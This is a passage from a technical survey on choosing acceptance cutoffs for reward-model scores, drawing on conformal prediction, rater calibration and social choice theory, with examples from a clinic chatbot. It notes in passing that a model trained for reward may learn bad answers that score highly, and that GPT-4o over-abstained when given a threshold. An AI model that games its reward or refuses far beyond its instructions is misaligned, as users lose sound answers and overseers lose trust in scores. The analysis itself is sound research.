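| 4 times | 80% | 2.19 |
| 19 times | 95% | 2.97 |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits this type of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. It also cites evidence against telling a language model the threshold and letting it decide. In earlier work, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%, so it seems safer to apply the cutoff outside the model.

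A default cutoff can misclassify answers even when the scores rank them well. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) studies a model called Jev that has to recognise when none of the proposed answers to an arithmetic problem is right. In one format, Jev generally scored correct answers above incorrect ones, but it often scored incorrect answers above the default cutoff of 0.5. The paper's remedy is to choose the cutoff on a separate set of development problems.

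Labels near the likely cutoff are the most useful for placing it. If raters accept 95 of 100 responses with scores near 2.97, the estimated acceptance rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Labelling 100 responses with scores near 10 would provide very little information about the rate at 2.97. Choosing responses by score doesn't bias the fit if the logistic curve is right, but the developer should also label some at random in case the curve is wrong.

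### One cutoff or several

A single curve for all prompts works badly if the offset varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose raters accept a response with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>), where *q* is its true quality relative to their standard. The reward model's score is *q* + 2 for questions about medicines and *q* − 2 for questions about cooking. Each topic accounts for half the responses at every score.

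For example, a medical answer that scores 2 might have a true quality of 0, and raters would accept it 50% of the time. A cooking answer with the same score might have a true quality of 4, and raters would accept it 98% of the time. The pooled acceptance rate of 74% is correct on average, but it is too high for medical answers and too low for cooking answers. Collecting more labels would make the pooled estimate more precise without correcting these errors.

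If the developer wants a 95% chance of acceptance, the pooled data put the cutoff at about 4.2:

| | Medicines | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which raters accept 95% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Global cutoff | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Acceptance rate at the global cutoff | 90% | 99.8% |

The global cutoff is too lenient where mistakes can injure someone. It is also too strict for cooking, where it rejects every answer scoring between 0.9 and 4.2, although raters would accept at least 95% of them.

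Fitting a separate *b* for each topic solves the problem in this example. Different topics may need different cutoffs anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns against using one threshold for all categories of unsafe content, because the consequences of errors and the share of unsafe cases both differ between categories.

But if the offset also varies among medical questions, a single cutoff for all of them has the same defect on a smaller scale. Removing the defect completely would require labels for every prompt, which is feasible for a fixed list of common questions but not for new ones. If the reward model already measures quality relative to each prompt's own standard, as Rho and Lee intend theirs to do, a single cutoff at zero is enough. The developer can check whether it does by comparing acceptance rates near zero across several types of prompt.

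### A conformal cutoff

The logistic curve may have the wrong shape, especially in the tails, where strict cutoffs usually fall. *Conformal* methods avoid this problem by using only the ranks of the scores. Suppose raters have found 99 unacceptable responses and the reward model has scored them. The developer takes the 95th smallest score as the cutoff and passes only responses that score higher.

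Now a new unacceptable response arrives. If it is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. To beat the cutoff, it must score higher than at least 95 of the old responses, so it must rank between 96th and 100th. Therefore

$$P(\text{the new unacceptable response passes})\;\le\;\frac{5}{100}=5\%$$

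Ties can only lower this probability, because a response whose score equals the cutoff doesn't pass. The argument doesn't assume a logistic curve or even a good reward model. If the scores were random numbers, the guarantee would still hold, but the cutoff would also reject about 95% of the acceptable responses.

With *n* unacceptable responses and a permitted error rate of *α*, the cutoff is the score in position ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉, counting from the lowest. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples, and a 1% limit at least 99. With exactly that many, the cutoff is the highest score among them. With fewer, only rejecting every response guarantees the permitted error rate.

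The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 examples. One set may contain unusually low scores and give a cutoff that lets through 8%. For continuous scores, the rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

The limit also holds only on average across prompts. If medical answers get inflated scores, they may make up most of the false acceptances. Computing a separate cutoff for each topic gives each topic its own guarantee, but the developer then needs enough unacceptable examples from every topic.

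### Errors among the accepted responses

Even when a cutoff is limited to passing 5% of unacceptable responses, they can make up much more than 5% of the responses it accepts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are unacceptable. About 45 of those pass. If half of the 100 acceptable responses also pass, 45 of the 95 accepted responses are unacceptable, or 47%.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, control this second rate, which statisticians call the *false discovery rate*. Their method starts with prompts for which people have supplied reference answers, so the developer can tell which of a fixed model's outputs are good enough. One part of these data trains a predictor of quality, and the rest forms a calibration set. Each new output gets a *conformal p-value*:

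$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of calibration outputs}}$$

The denominator of the p-value counts acceptable outputs as well as unacceptable ones, so the p-value depends on how common unacceptable outputs are. If 3 unacceptable outputs in a calibration set of 199 score at least as high as a new output, the new output's p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02.

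The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then decides how many outputs to accept. For a limit of 10% and five new outputs, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.02, the next with 0.04, and so on up to 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, the third is the last one below its comparison value, so the system accepts the first three outputs and sends the other two to a human expert. Gui and co-authors prove that, on average, at most 10% of the accepted outputs are unacceptable, provided the calibration and new cases are exchangeable.

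The method was tested on question answering and on model-written reports about X-ray scans. For the questions, an answer counted as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The guarantee therefore covers overlap, and acceptability only as far as the two agree. For example, a medical answer that left out the word "not" could share most of its words with the reference but mean the opposite.

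*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) points out that conformal p-values tend to be conservative, so conformal selection may accept few of the outputs that qualify. It proposes a method based on likelihood ratios. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) extends conformal selection to noisy data, which is relevant because raters mislabel some responses.

### Selected responses and changed models

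Best-of-N breaks the exchangeability condition if the developer set the cutoff using single, randomly generated responses. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the factor by which selection changes a response's chance of being returned:

$$N\times P(\text{a random response scores no higher})^{N-1}$$

Returning the highest-scoring of N = 16 responses makes a response at the 99th percentile of scores about 14 times as likely and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely, so most returned responses come from the top of the range. If a single unacceptable response passes the cutoff 5% of the time, the highest-scoring of 16 independent unacceptable responses passes 56% of the time.

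The developer can fix this by calibrating the whole system. They run best-of-16 on the calibration prompts, ask raters to judge the responses it returns, and compute the cutoff from the scores of the unacceptable ones. These responses have gone through the same selection as future ones, so the argument about ranks holds again. Switching to best-of-32 would require a new calibration.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which a system first selects which cases to classify. It restores a form of exchangeability by requiring a selection rule that treats calibration and new cases alike.

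Changing the language model causes a similar problem. If the developer trains it to earn higher reward scores, it may learn to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and the old cutoff will then pass too many of them. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal methods during training, makes its exchangeability argument separately for each saved version of the model and recalibrates periodically.

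Recalibration requires more labels as the model improves. Raters need to label about 200 responses to find 99 unacceptable ones if half are unacceptable, but about 5,000 if only 2% are.

Another option is to adjust the system as results come in. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that chooses a set of options each time and observes only whether the set contained a success. One of its methods keeps a running sum of past deviations from the target success rate and uses it to correct later choices. Its guarantee doesn't assume exchangeability, so it still holds when the data change. But the guarantee covers the long-run success rate, so a hospital might see many failures before the system adapts. Somebody also still has to report whether each attempt succeeded.

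### What a few queries add to rankings

Voting theorists have asked how much a few absolute questions improve a choice based on rankings. They usually measure the loss by *distortion*. Suppose each voter has a numerical value for each option, and an option's *welfare* is the sum of its values. The distortion of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{welfare of the best option}}{\text{welfare of the option the rule chooses}}$$

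over all the values that fit the voters' answers. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options. Half the voters prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, so a rule that uses only rankings might choose *a*. But *a*'s supporters may value both options at about 1/2, while *b*'s supporters value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. Option *b* then has about three times the welfare of *a*.

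The loss can be much larger with more options. Suppose each voter's values add up to 1. The plurality winner among *m* options is ranked first by at least 1/*m* of voters, each of whom values it at 1/*m* or more, so it achieves at least 1/*m*² of the highest possible welfare. The loss is therefore at most a factor of *m*², and no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can improve on that growth rate. Randomised rules can reduce the expected loss to a factor of about √*m*, as *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) also reports.

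Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, let the rule ask each voter for the exact value of a few options. The table leaves out constant factors:

| Information from each voter | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Ranking only, no randomness | *m*² |
| Ranking and 1 value | *m* |
| Ranking and about log *m* values | √*m* |
| Ranking and about (log *m*)² values | Constant |

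The results with values don't require each voter's values to add up to 1, and they still hold when answers are off by a constant factor.

The simplest method asks each voter to value her top *λ* options and treats the rest as worthless. With *m* options, its distortion is at most 1 + (*m* − 1)/*λ*. A more elaborate method uses binary search to find the lowest-ranked option that she values at least 1/√*m* as much as her favourite. For the same number of questions, binary search guarantees lower distortion only on long lists. With 16 options and five questions, the distortion is at most 8 with binary search and 4 with the simple method. With 1,024 options and 11 questions, it is at most 64 with binary search and 94 with the simple method.

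Later work closed some of the gaps. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) achieves about √*m* with two values per voter when the number of options is at least proportional to the number of voters. It also shows that no method using a fixed number *λ* of values per voter can reduce the growth below *m*<sup>1/*λ*</sup>.

In a *threshold approval vote*, a voter marks every option whose value reaches a stated level. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, by Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, studies such votes for residents choosing public projects. For example, voters might imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and select all that would receive at least 100. The distortion, meaning the worst-case loss of total value from having votes instead of exact values, grows roughly logarithmically with the number of projects *m*, compared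 with about √*m* for rankings. Threshold votes also did best in tests with data from two Boston budget elections.

The logarithmic result depends on drawing the threshold at random for each voter. According to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), if all voters share an arbitrary threshold, the distortion is at least √*m*, and it has no upper limit unless the voting rule is randomised. If the threshold is so high that nobody approves anything, the votes contain almost no information.

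Several well-spaced thresholds avoid this. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) gives a deterministic rule whose distortion is at most 2(2*m*)<sup>1/*t*</sup> for *m* options and *t* thresholds. For 16 options, the bound falls from 64 with one threshold to 4 with five.

However, passing one of these thresholds doesn't make an option acceptable. A nurse who divides 1,000 points among five dangerous answers must give at least one of them 200 or more, so that answer passes a threshold of 100. The binary search in the 2019 method has the same limitation because it measures every option against the voter's favourite, which may be dangerous too. Low distortion likewise guarantees only a choice close to the best one available.

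*Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) comes closer to the nurse's problem by studying voters who value each option at either 1 or 0, much like accepting or rejecting it. Each value is 1 with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. With rankings alone, the average distortion can grow in proportion to *m*, the number of options, which is no better than choosing at random. Asking each voter about one option keeps it to at most 27, however many options there are.

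The developer asks each voter about the option they ranked in position *pm*, rounded down, with a minimum of 1. With 15 options and *p* = 0.4, that is the 6th, and a voter who values it at 1 must also value everything above it at 1. The developer must know *p* in advance, and the result holds only on average. In the worst case, distortion with one question per voter is still at least about √*m* unless the method randomises. The example in which rankings perform so badly is also extreme, since it has on average only one approval in the whole electorate.

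## Whether raters have one stable cutoff

Binary search, calibration curves and rejection options all assume that a rater has a definite cutoff that stays fixed while the developer looks for it. But a rater might answer a different question from the one the developer meant, accept a response because the others were worse, or apply a standard that her colleagues don't share.

### Three places to put zero

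"Acceptable" can mean that a response does more good than harm, that it is better than no response, or that it meets a stated standard. The same response can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells the patient on blood-pressure tablets, "Many people take both, but keep the ibuprofen dose low." The nurse scores outcomes on a scale where 0 is neutral for the patient. She scores this answer −1 because it leaves out the risk to the kidneys, which she expects to do slight harm. Without an answer, the patient will probably take the full dose for weeks, which she scores −3. The clinic requires every answer to name the kidney risk, and the weakest answer that does so would score 2.

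| Zero point | Position on the nurse's scale | The answer relative to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral value | 0 | −1 | Reject |
| No response | −3 | +2 | Accept |
| The clinic's standard | 2 | −3 | Reject |

If the question arrives at noon, a patient who gets no answer will phone a pharmacist. Silence might then be worth +1, which would make the same answer worse than silence.

The methods in earlier sections use different zero points. The birthday-gift experiments measured value relative to receiving nothing, while the HelpSteer3 instructions set a very low written standard. A button marked "none is acceptable" could refer to any of these zero points unless the instructions explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes the same ambiguity in approval voting, where approving an option can mean saying "yes" to it, or calling it "good" or "satisfactory".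 It also describes critical-level utilitarianism, a theory of population ethics that separates zero welfare from a possibly higher level at which a life counts as decent.

A rater who sometimes judges whether a response is better than nothing, and sometimes whether it meets the clinic's standard, has no single cutoff, even if she answers each question consistently. Asking "Would you rather the patient saw this than nothing?" removes the ambiguity, but her answer doesn't show whether the response meets the clinic's standard.

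### Approval as a separate judgement

Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, treat the cutoff as a fact about each voter. Every voter ranks the candidates and also judges each one acceptable or unacceptable. Brams and Sanver call this combination a *preference-approval* and write it as *ab* | *cd*, with the approved candidates left of the bar. The only constraint is that a voter who approves a candidate must also approve every candidate they rank higher.

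Brams and Sanver (2006) describe rankings and approvals as different kinds of information and claim that "one cannot be derived from the other". Their published chapter (2009) claims only that the two "cannot necessarily be derived from one another". The weaker claim is safer, because on some theories a voter's ranking and beliefs about the other voters together determine the approval ballot.

Brams and Sanver propose using both rankings and approvals to choose a winner. If at least two candidates have majority approval, and a majority prefers one of them to each of the others, that candidate wins. Suppose two voters have the preference-approval *ab* | *c* and one has *bc* | *a*. All three approve *b* and two approve *a*, so both have majority approval. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* wins.

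The rule may suit an election, but if three nurses vote on medical answers, it picks an answer that one nurse would withhold over one that all three would send. It also elects the most approved candidate when no candidate has majority approval. A clinic could keep the approval stage and send nothing in that case.

This theory doesn't explain why a voter's cutoff falls where it does. Terzopoulou and colleagues deliberately take no position on what approval preferences are, and their theorems don't depend on one. But a developer who writes instructions for raters has to decide what approval should mean.

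### Approval as a strategic choice

A voter may also choose her cutoff to influence the result. According to Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, a rational voter approves everyone she prefers to the candidate she thinks is most likely to win, and nobody she likes less than that candidate. She approves this leader only if she prefers the leader to the expected runner-up. Laslier named this behaviour in *The Leader Rule* (2009).

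For a voter who prefers a to b to c to d, the rule gives:

| Expected leader | Expected runner-up | Her ballot |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | a |
| c | a | a, b |
| c | d | a, b, c |
| d | a | a, b, c |

Her opinions of the four candidates are the same in every row.

The rule is based on the fact that her ballot matters only if the top candidates finish within a vote of each other. Laslier assumes that each vote has a tiny, independent chance of going unrecorded, which makes such close finishes possible. In a large electorate, some close finishes are far more likely than others. Each trailing candidate's most likely close finish is with the leader, so the voter has to consider only whether she prefers that candidate to the leader. The leader's most likely close finish is with the runner-up. Close finishes among three or more candidates are rare enough to ignore.

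The resulting ballots are always sincere, and in equilibrium they elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. But they contain little information about acceptability. A voter may approve b only because she prefers b to the leader, even if she thinks both are dreadful. She also always approves her favourite and never approves her last choice, whatever she thinks of them.

A voter's cutoff also depends on the number of winners. Laslier and Van Der Straeten, in *Strategic voting in multi-winner elections with approval balloting*, find that a strategic voter compares each expected winner with the strongest expected loser, and each expected loser with the weakest expected winner. Suppose the same voter expects the candidates to finish in the order d, a, b, c. With one seat, she approves a, b and c to keep d from winning. With two seats, d and a are the expected winners and b is the strongest expected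 loser, so she approves a, whom she prefers to b, and no one else.

Raters of chatbot answers don't usually see polls. But a nurse who knows that the clinic will send whichever answer gets the most approvals, and who fears that a dangerous one is popular, has a reason to approve every answer she prefers to it. She no longer has that reason if the clinic asks about each answer separately and withholds the ones she rejects.

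### What moves approvals in experiments

*Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* describes an experiment designed to make truthful voting costly. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) showed participants five candidates, the votes each had so far, and the payoff they would receive if each one won:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
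| Votes so far | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With three winners, C and D are certain to win seats, and the others compete for the last one. If a participant approves everyone with a positive payoff, A, B and E tie on two votes, and the tie-break gives the seat to A, for a payoff of 0.05. If she approves only E, she earns 0.25. She may therefore approve one candidate instead of three, even though all three still have a positive payoff for her.

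*Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020) reports how paid Mechanical Turk participants voted in approval-voting games. With one winner, 57.9% of ballots named two or three candidates, and with two winners, 70.7% did. With three winners, 61.7% named exactly three. Ballot size depended on the person and on the number of winners. Within a scenario, increasing the uncertainty of the result by raising the number of missing votes had no significant effect.

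These participants may have taken "three winners" as a hint to pick three names. If so, the instruction "mark the good answers, up to three" could have the same effect on raters. But the participants were voting for money, so their ballots reflect strategy as well as any judgement of who was good enough. The results show that ballot size can change with the rules, but only suggest that a nurse's standard would change in the same way.

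The order of the options could also matter. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) models voters who examine options one at a time and use an earlier one as an anchor. In an extreme case, a voter sees her favourite first and then approves nothing else. A nurse who behaved this way might approve only answer A, her favourite, if she read it first, but more answers if she read it last. If A was the only answer she could accept, the order would make little difference. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many people vote this way. Developers can randomise the order so that no response always benefits from it, but each rater's approvals would still depend on the order she saw.

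How well raters agree also depends on the quality they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI responses meant as emotional support. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for a quality called "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64 for "Endorse". Still, a cutoff on "Endorse" would probably depend more on which expert set it than a cutoff on either of the other two.

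Rho and Lee assume that the rejection point can vary with the prompt but not with the other responses shown. A developer can test for such menu effects by showing raters the same response alone, beside a better one and beside a worse one. If the share of raters who call the response acceptable changes with what is shown beside it, the assumption is wrong.

### Are comparisons more valid than ratings?

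*Is It All Relative?* reviews research on judgements of people, such as ratings of employees' performance, and finds that comparative ratings were more valid than absolute ones. It suggests that humans may be better at comparing people than at rating each person without reference to others. This supports collecting comparisons when the aim is to rank people or responses.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, offers similar evidence. Annotators either compared items in pairs or rated them one at a time. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's was modestly higher for comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than for ratings (0.71 to 0.87). Annotators also used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

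If the difference in annotators' average ratings came from a constant shift, an item that the most lenient annotator rated 3.65 would get 2.30 from the strictest. With a pass mark of 3, they would disagree about whether it passed even if they ranked every item in the same order. Subtracting each annotator's average would remove the shift, but also any real difference in standards.

Raters can also agree about order and disagree about boundaries within a comparison task. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese compared roughly 100 pairs of responses per language, and a language model judged the same pairs. When neither called a tie, the speakers and the model picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether to call a tie. A tie boundary is different from an acceptability cutoff, but both require a rater to decide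 how much is enough.

Comparisons aren't always reliable, however. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with one another only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Raters can also agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. This doesn't show that they share a cutoff, because the correlation would be just as high if one rater always scored two points lower than the other. But the study also reports an agreement of 0.996 on a measure that does penalise such shifts. That figure is for the average of all nine raters, and the standard conversion gives about 0.965 for a single rater, so these nine people evidently used the scale in the same way as well as ranking the responses similarly.

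The evidence favors comparisons for ordering responses, though the size of their advantage depends on the task. This advantage doesn't help locate a cutoff, because even perfectly valid comparisons don't determine one. The agreement figures also don't show whether an individual rater is stable, because they compare different people. A strict rater may be equally strict next week. To check this, a developer has to show her the same responses again, after enough time for her to forget her earlier answers.

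### Different raters, different cutoffs

Some disagreement looks like stable differences in standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated AI responses about mental health differed systematically, with about 1.25 standard deviations between the strictest and the most lenient. The strictest rater judged the responses more harmful and less therapeutically adequate than the others did. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks and warns that the average of such ratings may match no expert's judgement.

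Acceptability ratings also vary between members of the public. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), average ratings on a seven-point scale ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. Differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variance, which the paper takes as evidence that people widely share these judgements. The remaining 63.3% comes from noise and differences between people.

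Raters may disagree most where a cutoff is most likely to fall. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 and disagreed most about those designed to have intermediate to high harm (0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1). Developers could therefore find near-perfect agreement on obvious cases even if raters disagree about a large share of the difficult ones.

### What pooling hides

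Suppose three raters all prefer response x to response y. Each may approve both, only x, or neither, so their identical rankings allow 27 approval profiles, including these:

| Approvals | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone approves both | 3 | 3 |
| Everyone approves only x | 3 | 0 |
| One approves both, one only x, one neither | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody approves either | 0 | 0 |

A comparison dataset would record three wins for x in every case.

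Adding a rejection option reveals some of this, but pooling the raters can hide it again. Suppose each rater sees one response alone and accepts it with a probability given by the logistic function of its distance above her own cutoff. A reward model that pools their answers learns the log-odds of the average acceptance rate:

| Distances above the three cutoffs | Average acceptance rate | Pooled score | Raters who usually accept |
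|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 68% | 0.74 | 3 |
| 2, 2, −1 | 68% | 0.74 | 2 |
| 5, −1, −1 | 51% | 0.04 | 1 |

The first two groups have the same pooled score, although one rater in the second group usually rejects the response. The last group's score is still positive, even though most of its raters usually reject the response. Rho and Lee acknowledge that a positive score represents the raters' average preference, not any individual's verdict.

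Pooling ordinary comparisons can also favour an option that most people reject. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard reward models effectively rank options by Borda count. In its example, two people prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on their comparisons favours red, even though three of the five prefer blue. If those three would accept only blue, most of the group finds the top-scoring option unacceptable.

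Keeping the individual verdicts allows other ways of combining them. Balinski and Laraki recommend taking the median of the raters' grades (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If five raters give an answer A, B, B, E and E, its median grade is B. A clinic worried about harm might instead use the lowest grade, E. Both are *order methods*, which use the grade at a fixed position in the sorted list. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among methods meeting some basic conditions, order methods are the only ones that prevent a rater from pulling the group's grade closer to her own by exaggerating, which she could do if the clinic used the average.

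When raters only accept or reject, taking the median grade gives the majority's verdict, and taking the lowest grade means a response passes only if every rater accepts it. Unanimity becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each rater independently has a 90% chance of accepting a response, three raters all accept it 73% of the time and ten all accept it 35% of the time. A clinic that uses the lowest grade and adds raters for accuracy would therefore also raise its standard.

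Developers make such choices whether or not they discuss them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists several, including whether to ask for yes-or-no judgments or rankings, how to word the instructions, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. It finds that technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Full approval ballots, on which a rater marks every acceptable response in a list, seem to be rare in alignment work.

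### A common zero line

Social choice theorists have studied what a shared cutoff adds to a group's rankings. Their starting point is Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
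- If everybody prefers x to y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

List's *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) relaxes the assumption that individuals supply only rankings. Each person has an ordinal welfare scale with a meaningful zero. We may stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that preserves the order and keeps zero fixed. The sizes of the gaps still mean nothing, but we can say whether an option leaves a person above or below zero.

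That is enough to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. One such rule is a *head count*, which ranks x above y if x puts fewer people below zero. If the numbers are equal, the ranking of one person, chosen in advance, decides. The head count gives a complete and transitive ranking, and it uses only what people think of x and y. If everybody prefers x to y, anyone below zero under x is also below zero under y, so x puts no more people below zero than y does. The tie-breaker prefers x too, so x ranks above y even if the numbers are equal. The tie-breaker isn't a dictator, because x can rank above y even when she prefers y.

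List calls such escape routes "limited", and an example with three nurses shows why. If one nurse rejects answer x and two reject y, the head count puts x first, whoever the tie-breaker is. But if all three nurses accept every answer, every count is zero and the tie-breaker's ranking becomes the group's. No other tie-breaking rule can avoid this while keeping Arrow's conditions, because the zero line only separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. When all three nurses accept everything, or all three reject everything, the line gives no information about which answer is better, so the group is back to combining rankings and Arrow's theorem applies again.

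A zero point helps only if it means the same thing to every rater. Suppose one nurse rejects answers that are worse than no answer, another rejects those that do more harm than good, and a third applies the clinic's written standard. The nurses could agree completely about the ibuprofen answer's effects and the clinic's rules, and still split two to one on whether to reject the answer.
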